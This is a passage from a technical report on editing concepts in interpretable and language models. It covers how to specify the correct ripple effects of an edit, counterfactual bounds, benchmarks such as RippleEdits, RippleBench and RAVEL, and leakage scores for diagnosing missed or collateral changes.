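The unlisted factor correctly stayed the same in this example, but $r$, the number that encodes it, should have changed. If the model had recomputed $r$ from the corrected concept, $r$ would have become 1 and the answer would have been exactly right. A hidden number's meaning can therefore change even when the number is held fixed, because the meaning may depend on a value that the user has just overwritten.

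The theorem also counts against a proposal that extra information is harmless if the residual contains everything about the label that the concepts lack and each concept's information sits in its own entry. The example satisfies the second condition exactly and gets arbitrarily close to satisfying the first as $p$ shrinks. These conditions describe where information is, but they don't restrict how the label predictor combines it.

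To find out how often trained models behave like the example built for the proof, Verghese and colleagues trained models with residual channels on the bird photographs. They used 80 lists of 50 concepts each, and the annotations of individual images instead of the species-level vote. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, the label loss was on average 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections than before any. The increase was larger for concept lists that left more of the label unexplained.

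Training the models to do well after all corrections turned this into a small improvement of 0.0019. But users rarely correct 50 concepts, and 91% of the correction orders still left the model worse off at some point than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for any single correction that raises the label loss reduced this share to 51%. It also cut the largest harm along the sampled orders from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004, while label accuracy stayed at about 78%.

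These harms are tiny compared with those in the theorem, and the percentages include any rise in loss above one hundred-millionth. The experiment shows only that truthful corrections often hurt a little. But the loss is averaged over a whole test set, so a few cases could have much larger errors.

The extra penalty trains the label predictor to handle a residual that no longer fits the concepts. CREAM limits the problem by randomly switching off the whole residual channel during training, so that the label depends more on the concepts. The CREAM paper recommends checking that the concepts account for more than half of the model's predictive power. Edits helped more in models where the concepts accounted for a larger share.

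Neither remedy changes the residual. The residual stochastic models of Marcou and colleagues do change it, using a learned covariance, but a single covariance for all inputs would fail on the example from the proof. When the corrected concept goes from 0 to 1, the residual has to go from 0 to 1 in half the cases and from 1 to 0 in the other half, so the concept and the residual are uncorrelated across the dataset. The model would need to use an update that depends on the input or recompute the residual after each correction.

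Probe-based edits can fail in the same way, although an ordinary network has no separate residual channel. The shortest edit changes the hidden vector only along the probe directions. Unnamed information in the other directions keeps its old values, and the upper layers may have learned to use those values together with the concept the doctor changed.

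## Specifying which changes count as correct

Editing one concept can change another because of a learned covariance, a causal arrow or two overlapping probes. To judge whether the other concept changed by the right amount, a developer needs a reference change, which is the change in each unedited concept that counts as correct for that edit. She should write it down before running the edit. Otherwise, if setting "lung cancer" to true raises the estimate for smoking, she can easily justify the increase, even if the edit was a hypothetical change that should have left the estimate the same.

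### Filling in the table

The meaning of the edit determines the rule, which the developer applies to each of the other concepts. Under the rule, a concept must change, must not change, or may change. It may change if the rule allows a change but the evidence doesn't settle whether there should be one or how large it should be. The developer also needs to record an amount of change and a reason for each concept, so that anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute.

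Suppose a branch hides a bird's crown, and a model has marked the bird as brown. A user who can see the body sets "yellow primary colour" to true. This is a correction, so the rule is conditioning. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

| Concept | Verdict | Amount | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown primary colour | Must change | Falls to 0 | The concept list allows one primary colour per bird |
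| Yellow crown (hidden) | Must change | Rises from 0.40 to about 0.85 | 85 of 100 similar labelled birds had one |
| Small size | May change | Ends between 0.60 and 0.75 | Yellow birds tend to be small, but there are few labelled cases |
| Yellow wing (in plain view) | May change | Moves by at most 0.05 | The picture already nearly settles it |
| Short bill | Must not change | Stays at 1 | The user confirmed it earlier |

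Only one row forbids a change, because under conditioning almost any concept can be evidence about another.

The earlier patient doesn't smoke and has bronchitis, but she has neither lung cancer nor a cough. Her doctor asks what would happen if she developed lung cancer. This is a hypothetical change, so the edit should change only the effects of cancer.

| Concept | Verdict | Amount | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
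| Smoking | Must not change | Stays at 0 | It is a cause of cancer |
| Bronchitis | Must not change | Stays at 1 | It shares a cause with cancer but isn't an effect of it |
| "Lung disease" (cancer or bronchitis) | Must not change | Stays at 1 | Bronchitis already makes it true by definition |
| Cough | Must change | Rises from 0 to between 0.75 and 1 | 80% of people with cancer cough, and 20% of people without it |
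| Fatigue | May change | Rises by any amount | The doctor expects an effect but has no figures |

The row for fatigue has no useful limits because nobody has measured the effect. The row for cough keeps the range found earlier, because the graph and the probabilities don't determine how coughs arise.

### Why the data and the graph leave a range

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine what an image would show if one feature were different. They also proved that knowing the true causal graph does not solve the problem in general.

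In one example, a set of face photographs shows grey hair on 40% of the old people and 20% of the young. Age affects hair colour. Age and gender are correlated, but neither causes the other. If a photograph of a young man without grey hair is edited to show him as old, his gender should stay the same, because the causal graph has no arrow from age to gender. The probability that his hair turns grey depends on a mechanism that the graph doesn't describe.

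Suppose a person's hair colour when young is unrelated to his hair colour when old. The young man then has the same chance of being grey when old as anyone else, 0.40. Suppose instead that 20% of people are grey at every age, and that ageing turns a quarter of the others grey. The proportion of old people who are grey is still $20\% + 0.25\times 80\% = 40\%$, but the young man is not among the 20% who are always grey, so his chance is 0.25. The two mechanisms have the same graph and produce the same photographs in the same proportions, so collecting more photographs would not help to choose between them.

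Counting people gives the limits. Of 100 young people, 20 are grey and 80 are not. If all of them were old, 40 would be grey. If the 20 stayed grey, the other 20 would have to come from the 80, which is 25% of them. If the 20 all lost their grey hair, 40 of the 80 would have to turn grey, which is 50%. When no hidden factor influences both age and hair colour, the general formula for the young man's chance $q$ is

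$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{old})}{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{young})}\right)\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{P(\text{grey}\mid\text{old})}{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{young})}\right).$$

For cancer and cough, the lower limit is $1-0.2/0.8=0.75$ and the upper limit is $0.8/0.8=1$, which is the range in the medical table.

Without the graph, even a probability of zero would be consistent with the photographs, because a hidden factor could cause both youth and dark hair while age had no effect on hair color.

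Unlabelled features also create ambiguity. Suppose half the people of every age in the photographs are smiling. A model in which ageing has no effect on smiling would produce the same photographs as one in which ageing makes every smiling person stop and everyone else start. Pan and Bareinboim show that both models are compatible with the same graph, because the graph allows age to affect unlabelled parts of the image.

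Knowledge about the mechanism can narrow the range. If ageing never restores colour to grey hair, the young man's chance is exactly 0.25. If cancer never stops anyone from coughing, the patient's chance of a cough is exactly 0.75. A doctor can defend or reject such assumptions, so they belong in the "ground" column.

Stronger assumptions can make the answer unique. *CAFE* (2026) proves that within a restricted class of causal models, the data determine each individual's counterfactual. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) gets a similar result by assuming that the background noise can be recovered from the observed values, which it calls a strong assumption. If $Y$ equals $X$ plus noise, we can tell from $X=1$ and $Y=2$ that the noise is 1. But if we observe that a patient doesn't cough, we learn only a range for her cough threshold. Most concept models use yes-or-no concepts, which will therefore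 usually violate this assumption.

### Settling for an answer within bounds

Pan and Bareinboim offer a weaker guarantee. The user picks a "care set" of labelled features. An edit is acceptable if the model reproduces the observed data and its probabilities for those features fall within the limits that the data and graph allow. If the user cares about gender, age and hair colour, an edit that makes the young man old must keep him male and give him grey hair with a probability between 0.25 and 0.50. An editor that changes his age and preserves everything else gives grey hair a probability of 0, so it fails. If the user leaves hair colour out of the care set, any probability of grey hair is acceptable.

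They prove that a model meets this standard if it fits the data exactly and its structure is consistent with the true graph. No real model fits its data exactly, so they also ran tests on coloured digits, some with a bar across the top. In one test, they asked what a red "3" with a bar would look like as a "6". The digit should stay red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 0.66. Their model stayed within these limits in all four runs. A model that relied on correlations often changed the colour, and one that treated the features as independent nearly always kept the bar.

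The guarantee is more informative when its limits are narrower. A model passes whether it removes the bar in 66% of cases or in all of them. For a doctor, a range of 0.75 to 1 for a cough is precise enough for most purposes, but a range of 0.1 to 0.9 would barely constrain the model.

In their later work, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, split the probability of an edited image into three factors:

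$$P(\text{edited image}\mid\text{original})=\mathbf{1}[X=x']\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[\text{non-effects unchanged}]\;\cdot\;P(\text{effects after the edit}\mid\text{original}).$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The edited feature $X$ must take its new value $x'$, anything that isn't an effect of $X$ must stay the same, and the effects follow their counterfactual distribution. A developer can use this formula as a template for the table of any hypothetical change. The graph alone determines the "must not" rows, and the difficulty described above affects only the amounts in the last factor.

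The later method also extends the guarantee to unlabelled features that the edited feature directly affects, as long as the edit doesn't change their other causes. In a test with digits whose bars could be thin or thick, the limits were only nine percentage points wide, and the method stayed within them without labels for bar width.

The method also works with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but the reference answers for ordinary photographs are much less certain. When the weather in a picture of a woman changes from sunny to rainy, Pan and Bareinboim expect her age and pose to stay the same and an umbrella to be likely. When they move a person from a grocery store to a garden, they expect the grocery bag to disappear, because people seldom take one there. These expectations are reasonable, but they come from common sense, and someone else might expect the bag to stay.

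The same ambiguity affects the final predictions of concept models. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes two models that learned from the same data and give every photograph the same attractiveness score. When asked how attractive a person would be if smiling, one raises the score and the other doesn't. The researchers restore a unique answer by restricting which features the label predictor may use. If it uses high cheekbones, which a smile affects, the answer depends on how this person's cheekbones would change, and the data don't determine that. Dropping this feature removes the ambiguity, but the predictor loses whatever accuracy it contributed.

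### Simulators and real cases

A simulator with known equations gives the most complete reference answer. *scCBGM* (2026), which edits concepts in models of gene activity in single cells, describes how to produce such an answer. The simulator generates a cell, then generates it again with one concept changed and all the background noise held fixed. The two versions are a true counterfactual pair, and a researcher can compare an edited model's output with the changed version.

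A simulator's reference answer is unique only because whoever wrote the simulator chose a mechanism. Two simulators of the grey-hair example could produce identical photographs but give different reference answers, 0.40 and 0.25. Success on a simulator is good evidence that a method can recover the consequences of a known mechanism, but weak evidence about patients whose mechanisms nobody knows.

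Labelled real cases don't have this weakness, and they work well for checking corrections. As in the earlier check on learned statistics, a developer can compare the updated estimates with hand-made labels for cases that users corrected. She needs many such cases, because each crown is labelled either yellow or not, and one label can't confirm an estimate of 0.85. The labels also have to describe the individual bird, which CUB's species-level labels don't.

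Real cases are much less useful for hypothetical changes, because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without cancer. A randomised trial can measure the average effect of a treatment, which is the result of a do-intervention on the whole group, but not what would have happened to a particular patient. No such trial is possible for a concept like lung cancer.

### Logical rules and facts in language models

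Researchers who edit facts in language models have met the same problem. They might change a model's weights so that it names a new football club for Lionel Messi. Early tests checked whether the model gave the new answer and whether unrelated facts had survived. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that other facts, such as the league he plays in, should change too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince a new sibling:

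| Criterion | Fact to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The new sibling's siblings | Must change to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Must change to include the new sibling's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | Must change |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name | Must change |
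| Preservation | Tyka Nelson, an existing sibling | Must not change |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Must not change |

To produce such tests in bulk, Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering only 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling". For each relation, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out the new answers.

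Their treatment of mothers shows how hard this is. According to the last criterion, a new sibling leaves Prince's mother unchanged. But under one of their example rules, the mother of one sibling is also the mother of the other, so the new sibling's mother becomes Prince's mother. The edit is also consistent with Prince's mother becoming the new sibling's mother, or with the two sharing only a father.

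Editing methods that changed weights did badly on the benchmark at the time, with average accuracy between 38% and 66% across the models. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit, still describes logical generalization as the most challenging of the categories.

Logical rules work best for definitions. For example, a bird with a yellow primary colour doesn't have a brown one, and this holds for every bird. Rules can't supply the 0.85 for a yellow crown, because a yellow body makes a yellow crown likely but not certain. They also cover only what someone has thought to write down. RippleEdits tests facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues would expect an edit to France's capital to leave Poland's population unchanged, but they don't test this, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine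 automatically which facts an edit should affect.

### Bayesian posteriors and human judgement

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) wanted a reference answer for consequences that are likely but not certain. They created an artificial world in which some facts about a person make others more probable, such as where someone studied affecting their occupation. They trained a small language model on sentences about this world and fitted a separate Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, they used the Bayesian model to calculate the probability that the language model should assign to every related fact.

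For occupations, the calculation averages over the schools that a person might have attended:

$$P(\text{job})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability that a woman attended a certain school to 0.95. Suppose also that 60% of that school's graduates are politicians, compared with 4% at the only other school she might have attended. The correct probability that she is a politician is $0.95\times 0.60+0.05\times 0.04\approx 0.57$. The calculation uses 0.95 because Hase and colleagues give each edit a stated weight of evidence instead of treating it as certain.

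When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the edited language model always gave the new fact correctly but answered the related question correctly only 1% of the time. Its predictions about other people hardly changed. The editing method therefore avoided most unintended changes but made almost none of the intended changes to related answers. The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

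A Bayesian reference gives the exact size of each correct change, but the sizes depend on the Bayesian model. Hase and colleagues assumed that they knew which facts depend on which, and they note that a different design could use evidence about Harvard graduates in estimates about Yale graduates. Their formula also works in only one direction. A new school changes the expected occupation but not the reverse, although learning that someone is an architect should make a school of architecture more likely. A developer who uses this approach for corrections should condition in both directions.

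Several of the twelve open problems that Hase and colleagues list apply to concept edits as well:

- An edit can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American or both Canadian. The hypothetical change to "lung disease" had the same ambiguity.
- An edit can lack context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source and no sign of whether it is a report or a supposition.
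- The right conclusion depends on background beliefs. A reference change therefore has to name the population it assumes, as the clinics with different smoking rates showed.

Hase and colleagues doubt that asking people for the probabilities instead would work well. Their example is estimating how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. Most people don't know enough to answer, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are often poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty. Averaging the answers can make things worse, because if half the experts say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

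People judge the direction of a change, or whether there should be one, more reliably than its size. A radiologist may not know how much cancer raises the chance of fatigue but be sure that cancer doesn't lower it. The table can record that judgement without a made-up number. If experts disagree, the developer can enter the range of their answers and avoid drawing strong conclusions from that row when the range is wide.

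### What semantic distance can and can't replace

Writing rules by hand for every edit is slow, so *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses closeness of meaning instead. It studies unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model and so counts as a removal in this report. A model that unlearns anthrax may also get worse at questions about flu, vaccines or basic immunology.

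Their software finds Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from the target topic and has a language model write multiple-choice questions about each. It then compares accuracy before and after the removal. The average loss at distance $x$ from the target $c$ is

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\;\big|\;d(c,c')=x\,\big],$$

where $U$ is accuracy on questions about a neighbouring topic $c'$, $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the edited one, and $d$ is the distance between topics. Plotting $R$ against $x$ gives a curve that shows how far the damage spreads.

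Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with about 353,000 questions related to biological weapons. For nearly all the methods, accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance, though some caused large losses everywhere. For the two methods tested on several families of language model, accuracy varied with distance in nearly the same way in each family, so how far the losses spread seems to depend mainly on the method. Accuracy fell much less on close neighbours than on the original test questions. A developer who looked only at the original questions could believe that a model had lost a whole topic when it had lost little more than particular wordings.

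The curve measures what changed but doesn't specify what should have changed. Rinberg and colleagues say the loss should be large near the target and small far away, but they don't say what shape the curve should have in between. To check their distances, they asked people which of two topics was closer to a third. When one was close and the other distant, people's answers matched the software's distances 85% to 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the software measures similarity of meaning, but not that similar topics depend on each other.

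The similarity between two concepts is often a poor guide to how editing one should change the other. The software's seven nearest neighbours for Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, included a music album of the same name and the blood orange. In the medical table, "bronchitis" is close in meaning to "lung cancer" but must not change. "Small" and "medium" are both sizes, but confirming one should lower the other to zero, which a distance cannot express because it has no sign. Rinberg and colleagues say that their retrieval method captures co-occurrence, not causal or logical relationships.

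Semantic distance can reveal unexpected changes that hand-written rules miss. An unlearning method might suppress information about two researchers together merely because their names often appear in the same texts. RippleEdits can't detect this, because no logical rule connects the two. But semantic distance is an imperfect guide to where such changes occur. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that they come mainly from correlations in the model's internal representation, which can differ from people's understanding of what is related. A developer can use semantic distance to choose extra concepts to check, including some distant ones, but she needs another basis for deciding whether each should have changed.

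Even if we knew exactly how concepts depend on one another, someone would still have to decide how much immunology a model may lose to make it less useful for building weapons. A biosecurity agency and a medical school could agree on every measurement but disagree about how much loss to accept for each reduction in that usefulness.

### Choosing which causal paths are acceptable

Fairness raises the same kind of question about decisions. De Felice and colleagues say that models that ignore real causal mechanisms make fairness constraints harder to implement. A causal graph helps by listing the paths through which a sensitive attribute, such as gender, can affect a decision, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

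In an invented example, a hiring model scores applicants out of 100, and changing an applicant's gender from female to male raises her score by 13 points. Five of these points come directly from the gender concept. The other eight come through years of experience, because the women took more career breaks. The employer accepts the eight points, arguing that experienced people do the job better. A critic rejects them because the career breaks reflect an unequal division of childcare. They agree on the graph and all the numbers, but the correct change in the score is eight points by the employer's standard and zero by the critic's.

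A blocking test that holds experience fixed would isolate the five-point direct effect, which both of them reject. It can't settle their dispute about the other eight points, because the choice to hold experience fixed already excludes the path through experience.

The developer also has to say what changing an applicant's gender means. If it means changing only the entry on the application form, her career stays the same, so her experience must too. If it means asking how her life would have gone as a man, her experience probably would have been different. Keeping it fixed would then misrepresent what would have happened, even if one thinks experience should not count.

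The table for a fairness test therefore needs an extra column. One column records how each concept would change, which is a question of fact, and the other records whether that change may influence the decision. For experience, the critic would write "must change" in the first and "no" in the second. The "no" is a policy choice, so the developer should record who made it and why. If a company later changes its policy, that entry will change even though the graph and the data are the same.

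## Testing an edit and diagnosing what went wrong

To test an edit, a developer records the model's estimate for every concept, makes the edit, records every estimate again and compares the changes with the table of reference changes. She should record probabilities as well as yes-or-no predictions, because a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 may be a large error even though the prediction stays at "no".

A useful first test is an empty edit, which sets a concept to the value it already has. If the estimates for other concepts change, the cause is either random sampling or the editing procedure. Chen and Zhao's circuit model would fail this test, because its first edit pulls every concept towards the circuit's estimates, whatever value the user enters.

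### Splitting the error in two

For an unedited concept $j$, let $r_j$ be the reference change and $o_j$ the observed change. The part of the reference change that the edit delivered is

$$d_j=\begin{cases}\min(|o_j|,|r_j|) & \text{if } o_j \text{ and } r_j \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the error is then either missed propagation or collateral change:

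$$\text{missed}_j=|r_j|-d_j,\qquad \text{collateral}_j=|o_j|-d_j.$$

Suppose the estimate for a yellow crown should rise by 45 percentage points. If it rises by 30, the edit has missed 15 points. If it rises by 60, the extra 15 points are collateral change. If it falls by 10, the edit has missed all 45 points and added 10 points of collateral change. Missed change and collateral change always add up to the total error, $|o_j-r_j|$.

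When the table gives a range, the developer measures the error from the value in the range that is closest to the observed one. For the patient whose chance of a cough should rise from 0 to between 0.75 and 1, an estimate of 0.60 is 15 percentage points too low, and any estimate within the range has no error.

She should split the error for each case before averaging. Suppose an edit that should change nothing raises one patient's estimate from 0.65 to 0.95 and lowers another's from 0.35 to 0.05. The average change is zero, although each estimate moved by 0.30. If she has only yes-or-no labels, she can't score single cases this way, so she has to group cases with similar estimates and compare each group's average estimate with the share of the group that has the concept.

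### The same output, scored twice

In the four-concept medical example, a user sets "lung cancer" to true for a patient about whom the model knows only the base rates. If this is a correction, the estimates should rise by 51 points for smoking, 56 for cough and 15 for bronchitis. If it is a hypothetical change, cough should rise by 56 points and the other two should stay where they are. These are the total errors over the three concepts, in percentage points:

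| Rule | Edit read as a correction | Edit read as a hypothetical change |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 122 missed | 56 missed |
| Conditioning | 0 | 66 collateral |
| Do-intervention | 66 missed | 0 |

The conditioned output is exactly right if the doctor is reporting a biopsy, but wrong by 66 points if she is asking what would happen if the patient developed cancer. The numbers on her screen are the same in both cases, so a test suite that stores only the edited concept and its new value can't grade the result. Each test case also has to record what the edit means.

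Overwriting never changes other concepts, so a developer who checked only for unwanted changes would give it a perfect score in both columns, even though it misses every change the edit should make.

### What average accuracy leaves out

In the usual, simpler test, researchers correct some concepts on a test set and check whether predictions for the others become more accurate. Among the 1,000 imaginary patients, a truthful correction to "lung cancer" applies to the 74 who have it. If every estimate above 0.5 counts as a "yes", average accuracy on the other three concepts is 72% after conditioning, 48% after a do-intervention and 28% after overwriting.

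That is the right order for corrections. But a developer building a "what if?" tool would get the same three figures and might reject the do-intervention, even though it is the correct rule for her tool. The labels describe patients as they are, so they can't show what would happen if a patient's condition changed.

Even for corrections, a model gains accuracy from any correlation that the training and test data share, including an accidental one. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and "portable scan" is one of the model's concepts. Raising the model's estimate for "portable scan" whenever a doctor confirms cancer will improve accuracy on both training and test data from that hospital. At a clinic with no portable machine, every such update is wrong.

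A model's accuracy before an edit also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy afterward. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of computer-generated 3D scenes that differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Before any edit, both predicted the concepts and the label with 100% accuracy. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concept values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse.

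Shortcuts can stay hidden in the same way. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) gave 75% of their training pictures a background colour that matched the label. On clean pictures, the model predicted the concepts about as well as one trained without the colours, but it predicted the label poorly, even though the label depended only on those concepts. The researchers suspect that its concept values also encoded the background. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, by Huang, Lai and Yue, hiding parts of a bird raised a model's scores for several of the hidden features, and the model still named the species correctly.

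### Harder tests

One remedy is to test cases that break the usual pattern, such as yellow-bodied birds with dark crowns. The developer should choose pictures that show the exception, because the correct update is then close to zero. If a branch hides the crown, the model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict that it is dark. The developer should report results for exceptions alongside those for ordinary cases, since a model can do well on exceptions by never propagating edits. If a dataset has too few exceptions, the developer can generate pictures of them, as in the experiment with tori and icospheres.

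A stronger version of the test reverses a correlation throughout the test set, as in the coloured-digit test. The correct result again depends on whether the edit is a hypothetical change or a correction. For a hypothetical change to "lung cancer", the reference for cough is the same in every clinic. For a correction, the reference for smoking has to come from the local base rate, so a model that gives 81% in a clinic where the right figure is 71% has 10 points of collateral change. Complete reversals are rare in practice, so a test built on one makes leaving correlated concepts unchanged look safer than it usually is.

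Deliberately wrong edits test whether the value the user enters matters. Suppose a tester sets "lung cancer" to false for patients who have it. Conditioning should lower the estimates for smoking from 0.30 to 0.26 and for cough from 0.24 to 0.20, which makes both less accurate for these patients. If the other concepts improve as much after a false edit as after a true one, the improvement must come from something other than the entered value, such as base rates that any edit brings in. False edits also measure how far a user's mistake spreads, because a model that propagates corrections well will propagate mistakes too.

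*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a related check, which found that the benefit of editing depends on choosing the right concepts. The model computes concept scores for a picture and for the name of each class, then picks the class whose scores match best. Raising the scores of the concepts present in each bird photograph increased accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. When the researchers shuffled the concepts, so that each edit raised the same number of scores but for the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 53.5%. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the real edits raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, and the shuffled ones lowered it slightly, to 81.1%.

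An edit is easiest to interpret when the edited concept is known to be unrelated to the others. A developer can create such a concept by tossing a coin for each training picture, adding a thin border if it lands heads, and training the model to predict "has a border" like any other concept. Editing this concept should change no other, whether the edit is a correction or a hypothetical change, so developers don't need to agree on a causal graph first. With 10,000 pictures, chance correlations between the border and other concepts will typically be about 0.01. If another concept changes much more than a correlation of that size would produce, the change is collateral.

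### Oracle impurity

Some scores examine a model's concept values without making an edit. The oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measures whether the model's value for one concept reveals more about another than the true label would. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the model's value or vector for concept $i$. They measure its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the concept above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These results fill a table $\pi(\hat c,c)$. A second table, $\pi(c,c)$, holds the results of predicting each concept from the true labels instead. With $k$ concepts,

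$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\big\|_F,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. Zero means that the tables agree, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two concepts are unrelated in the data, so each true label predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. If each of the model's values predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.9, two entries differ by 0.4, and the score is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.57$. If the true labels also predicted each other with an AUC of 0.9, the score would be 0. Correlation between concepts therefore worsens a model's score only if the model's values predict the other concept better or worse than the true labels do.

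To check the impurity score, the researchers built two artificial sets of values for five correlated concepts. Both used numbers from 0.95 to 1 for "true" and from 0 to 0.05 for "false". In the pure set, the position within each range was random. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 parts and used the choice of part to encode the other four concepts. Rounding the numbers gives the same perfect predictions for both sets, but the impurity score was 4.7% for the pure set and 22.6% for the impure one. Most of the older scores they tried, from research on separating independent factors, were practically the same for both.

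They also linked impurity to the effects of edits. They compared two models of simple shapes that had similar accuracy, one of which passed probabilities to its label predictor while the other passed logits. Random corrections improved label predictions in the probability model but made them much worse in the logit model, which had higher impurity. An edit in a standard bottleneck doesn't change the other entries, but it can remove or distort information about another concept that the label predictor was using from the edited entry.

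The score is a limited test of propagation because it uses the dependence in the labels as the standard, so a model that exactly copies an accidental correlation gets a perfect score of zero. It also doesn't involve changing the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that the score failed to distinguish models that used the right part of a picture from models that relied on other parts.

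Parisini and colleagues also found impurity scores well above zero for models that can't leak information because they pass only hard 0-or-1 values from a separately trained concept predictor. The score varied a lot between runs on the same model, because each run requires training new networks. A companion measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect information about a concept spread across several apparently unrelated ones. It was also very high for these leak-free models, and it tended to be lower where leakage was worse.

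Their replacement uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy $H$, the uncertainty in a single variable. Dividing the mutual information of two variables by the geometric mean of their entropies gives a figure between 0 and 1:

$$N(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

The interconcept leakage score is the amount by which this figure is higher for the model's values of concepts $i$ and $j$ than for their true labels:

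$$\text{leakage}_{ij}=\max\{0,\;N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\}.$$

A second score, for concepts-task leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between each concept and the label. Neither score requires training a network, and both were close to zero for the leak-free models.

The evidence is stronger for the label score than for the score between concepts. Parisini and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlated with the accuracy that models lost when all their concepts were corrected. On the bird photographs, the correlation was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage, 0.67 for interconcept leakage and 0.44 for oracle impurity. Concepts-task leakage correlated more strongly than oracle impurity on all eight datasets, while interconcept leakage did so on only five and was slightly worse on the other three.

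Like the older scores, the new scores use the dependence found in the labels as their reference. Their formula replaces negative differences with zero, so a model that has failed to learn a real relation between two concepts gets the same score as one that has learned it correctly. The new scores can therefore indicate leakage but can't detect missed propagation. The older scores are still in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

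### Cause and isolate scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes to the opposite extreme and allows no dependence between attributes. It tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city inside a language model without changing others. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, take the part of its hidden vector that supposedly stores the continent, and insert it while the model processes a prompt about Paris.

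The cause score is the share of continent questions where the model now gives Tokyo's answer, "Asia". The isolate score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as language, where it still gives the answer for Paris. The final score is the average of the two. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

On the language model Llama2-7B, the best method scored 60.1% on cities and other items that it hadn't seen in training, and 65.6% on new prompts. An edit that did nothing would average about 50% (about 0% for cause and 100% for isolate), because Huang and colleagues mostly use questions that the model already answers correctly. Three of the seven methods scored below 50% on new items.

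RAVEL's isolate score counts every change to another attribute as a failure. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, its continent should become Asia. A benchmark such as RippleEdits, which includes logical rules, would require that change, but it lowers the isolate score in RAVEL. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that country determines continent, and say that they are studying whether attributes can be separated, while RippleEdits studies what an edit entails. A high isolate score therefore suggests that a network stores two attributes separately, but it may also mean that the edit failed to make changes needed for consistency.

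Some of the failures do look like collateral change. None of the five methods trained with labelled examples could separate latitude from longitude, although neither determines the other. They also couldn't separate country from language, but that case is less clear because moving a city to another country might or might not change the language its people speak.

*SAEBench* (2025) includes both scores in a wider benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden vector as a longer list of mostly zero values, each intended to stand for one concept. It keeps the same reference, so an ideal edit changes Paris's country to Japan but leaves its language as French. A developer can adapt the scores to her own purpose by computing the isolate score only for attributes that must not change and a cause score for those that must.

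### Amplified attributes in edited images

Collateral change can also exaggerate a concept without switching it on or off. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found this in a system that edits chest x-rays to show how they would look if the patient's sex, race or disease were different. They assumed these three attributes were independent, so editing one shouldn't affect the others.

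A disease classifier trained on real x-rays had an AUC of 94.2% on real x-rays and 97.8% on x-rays edited to change only the patient's sex. The edits had made disease easier to detect, because healthy patients looked healthier and sick patients looked sicker. Averaging the change in predicted disease over all patients could hide this, since the increases in sick patients and the decreases in healthy ones may cancel out.

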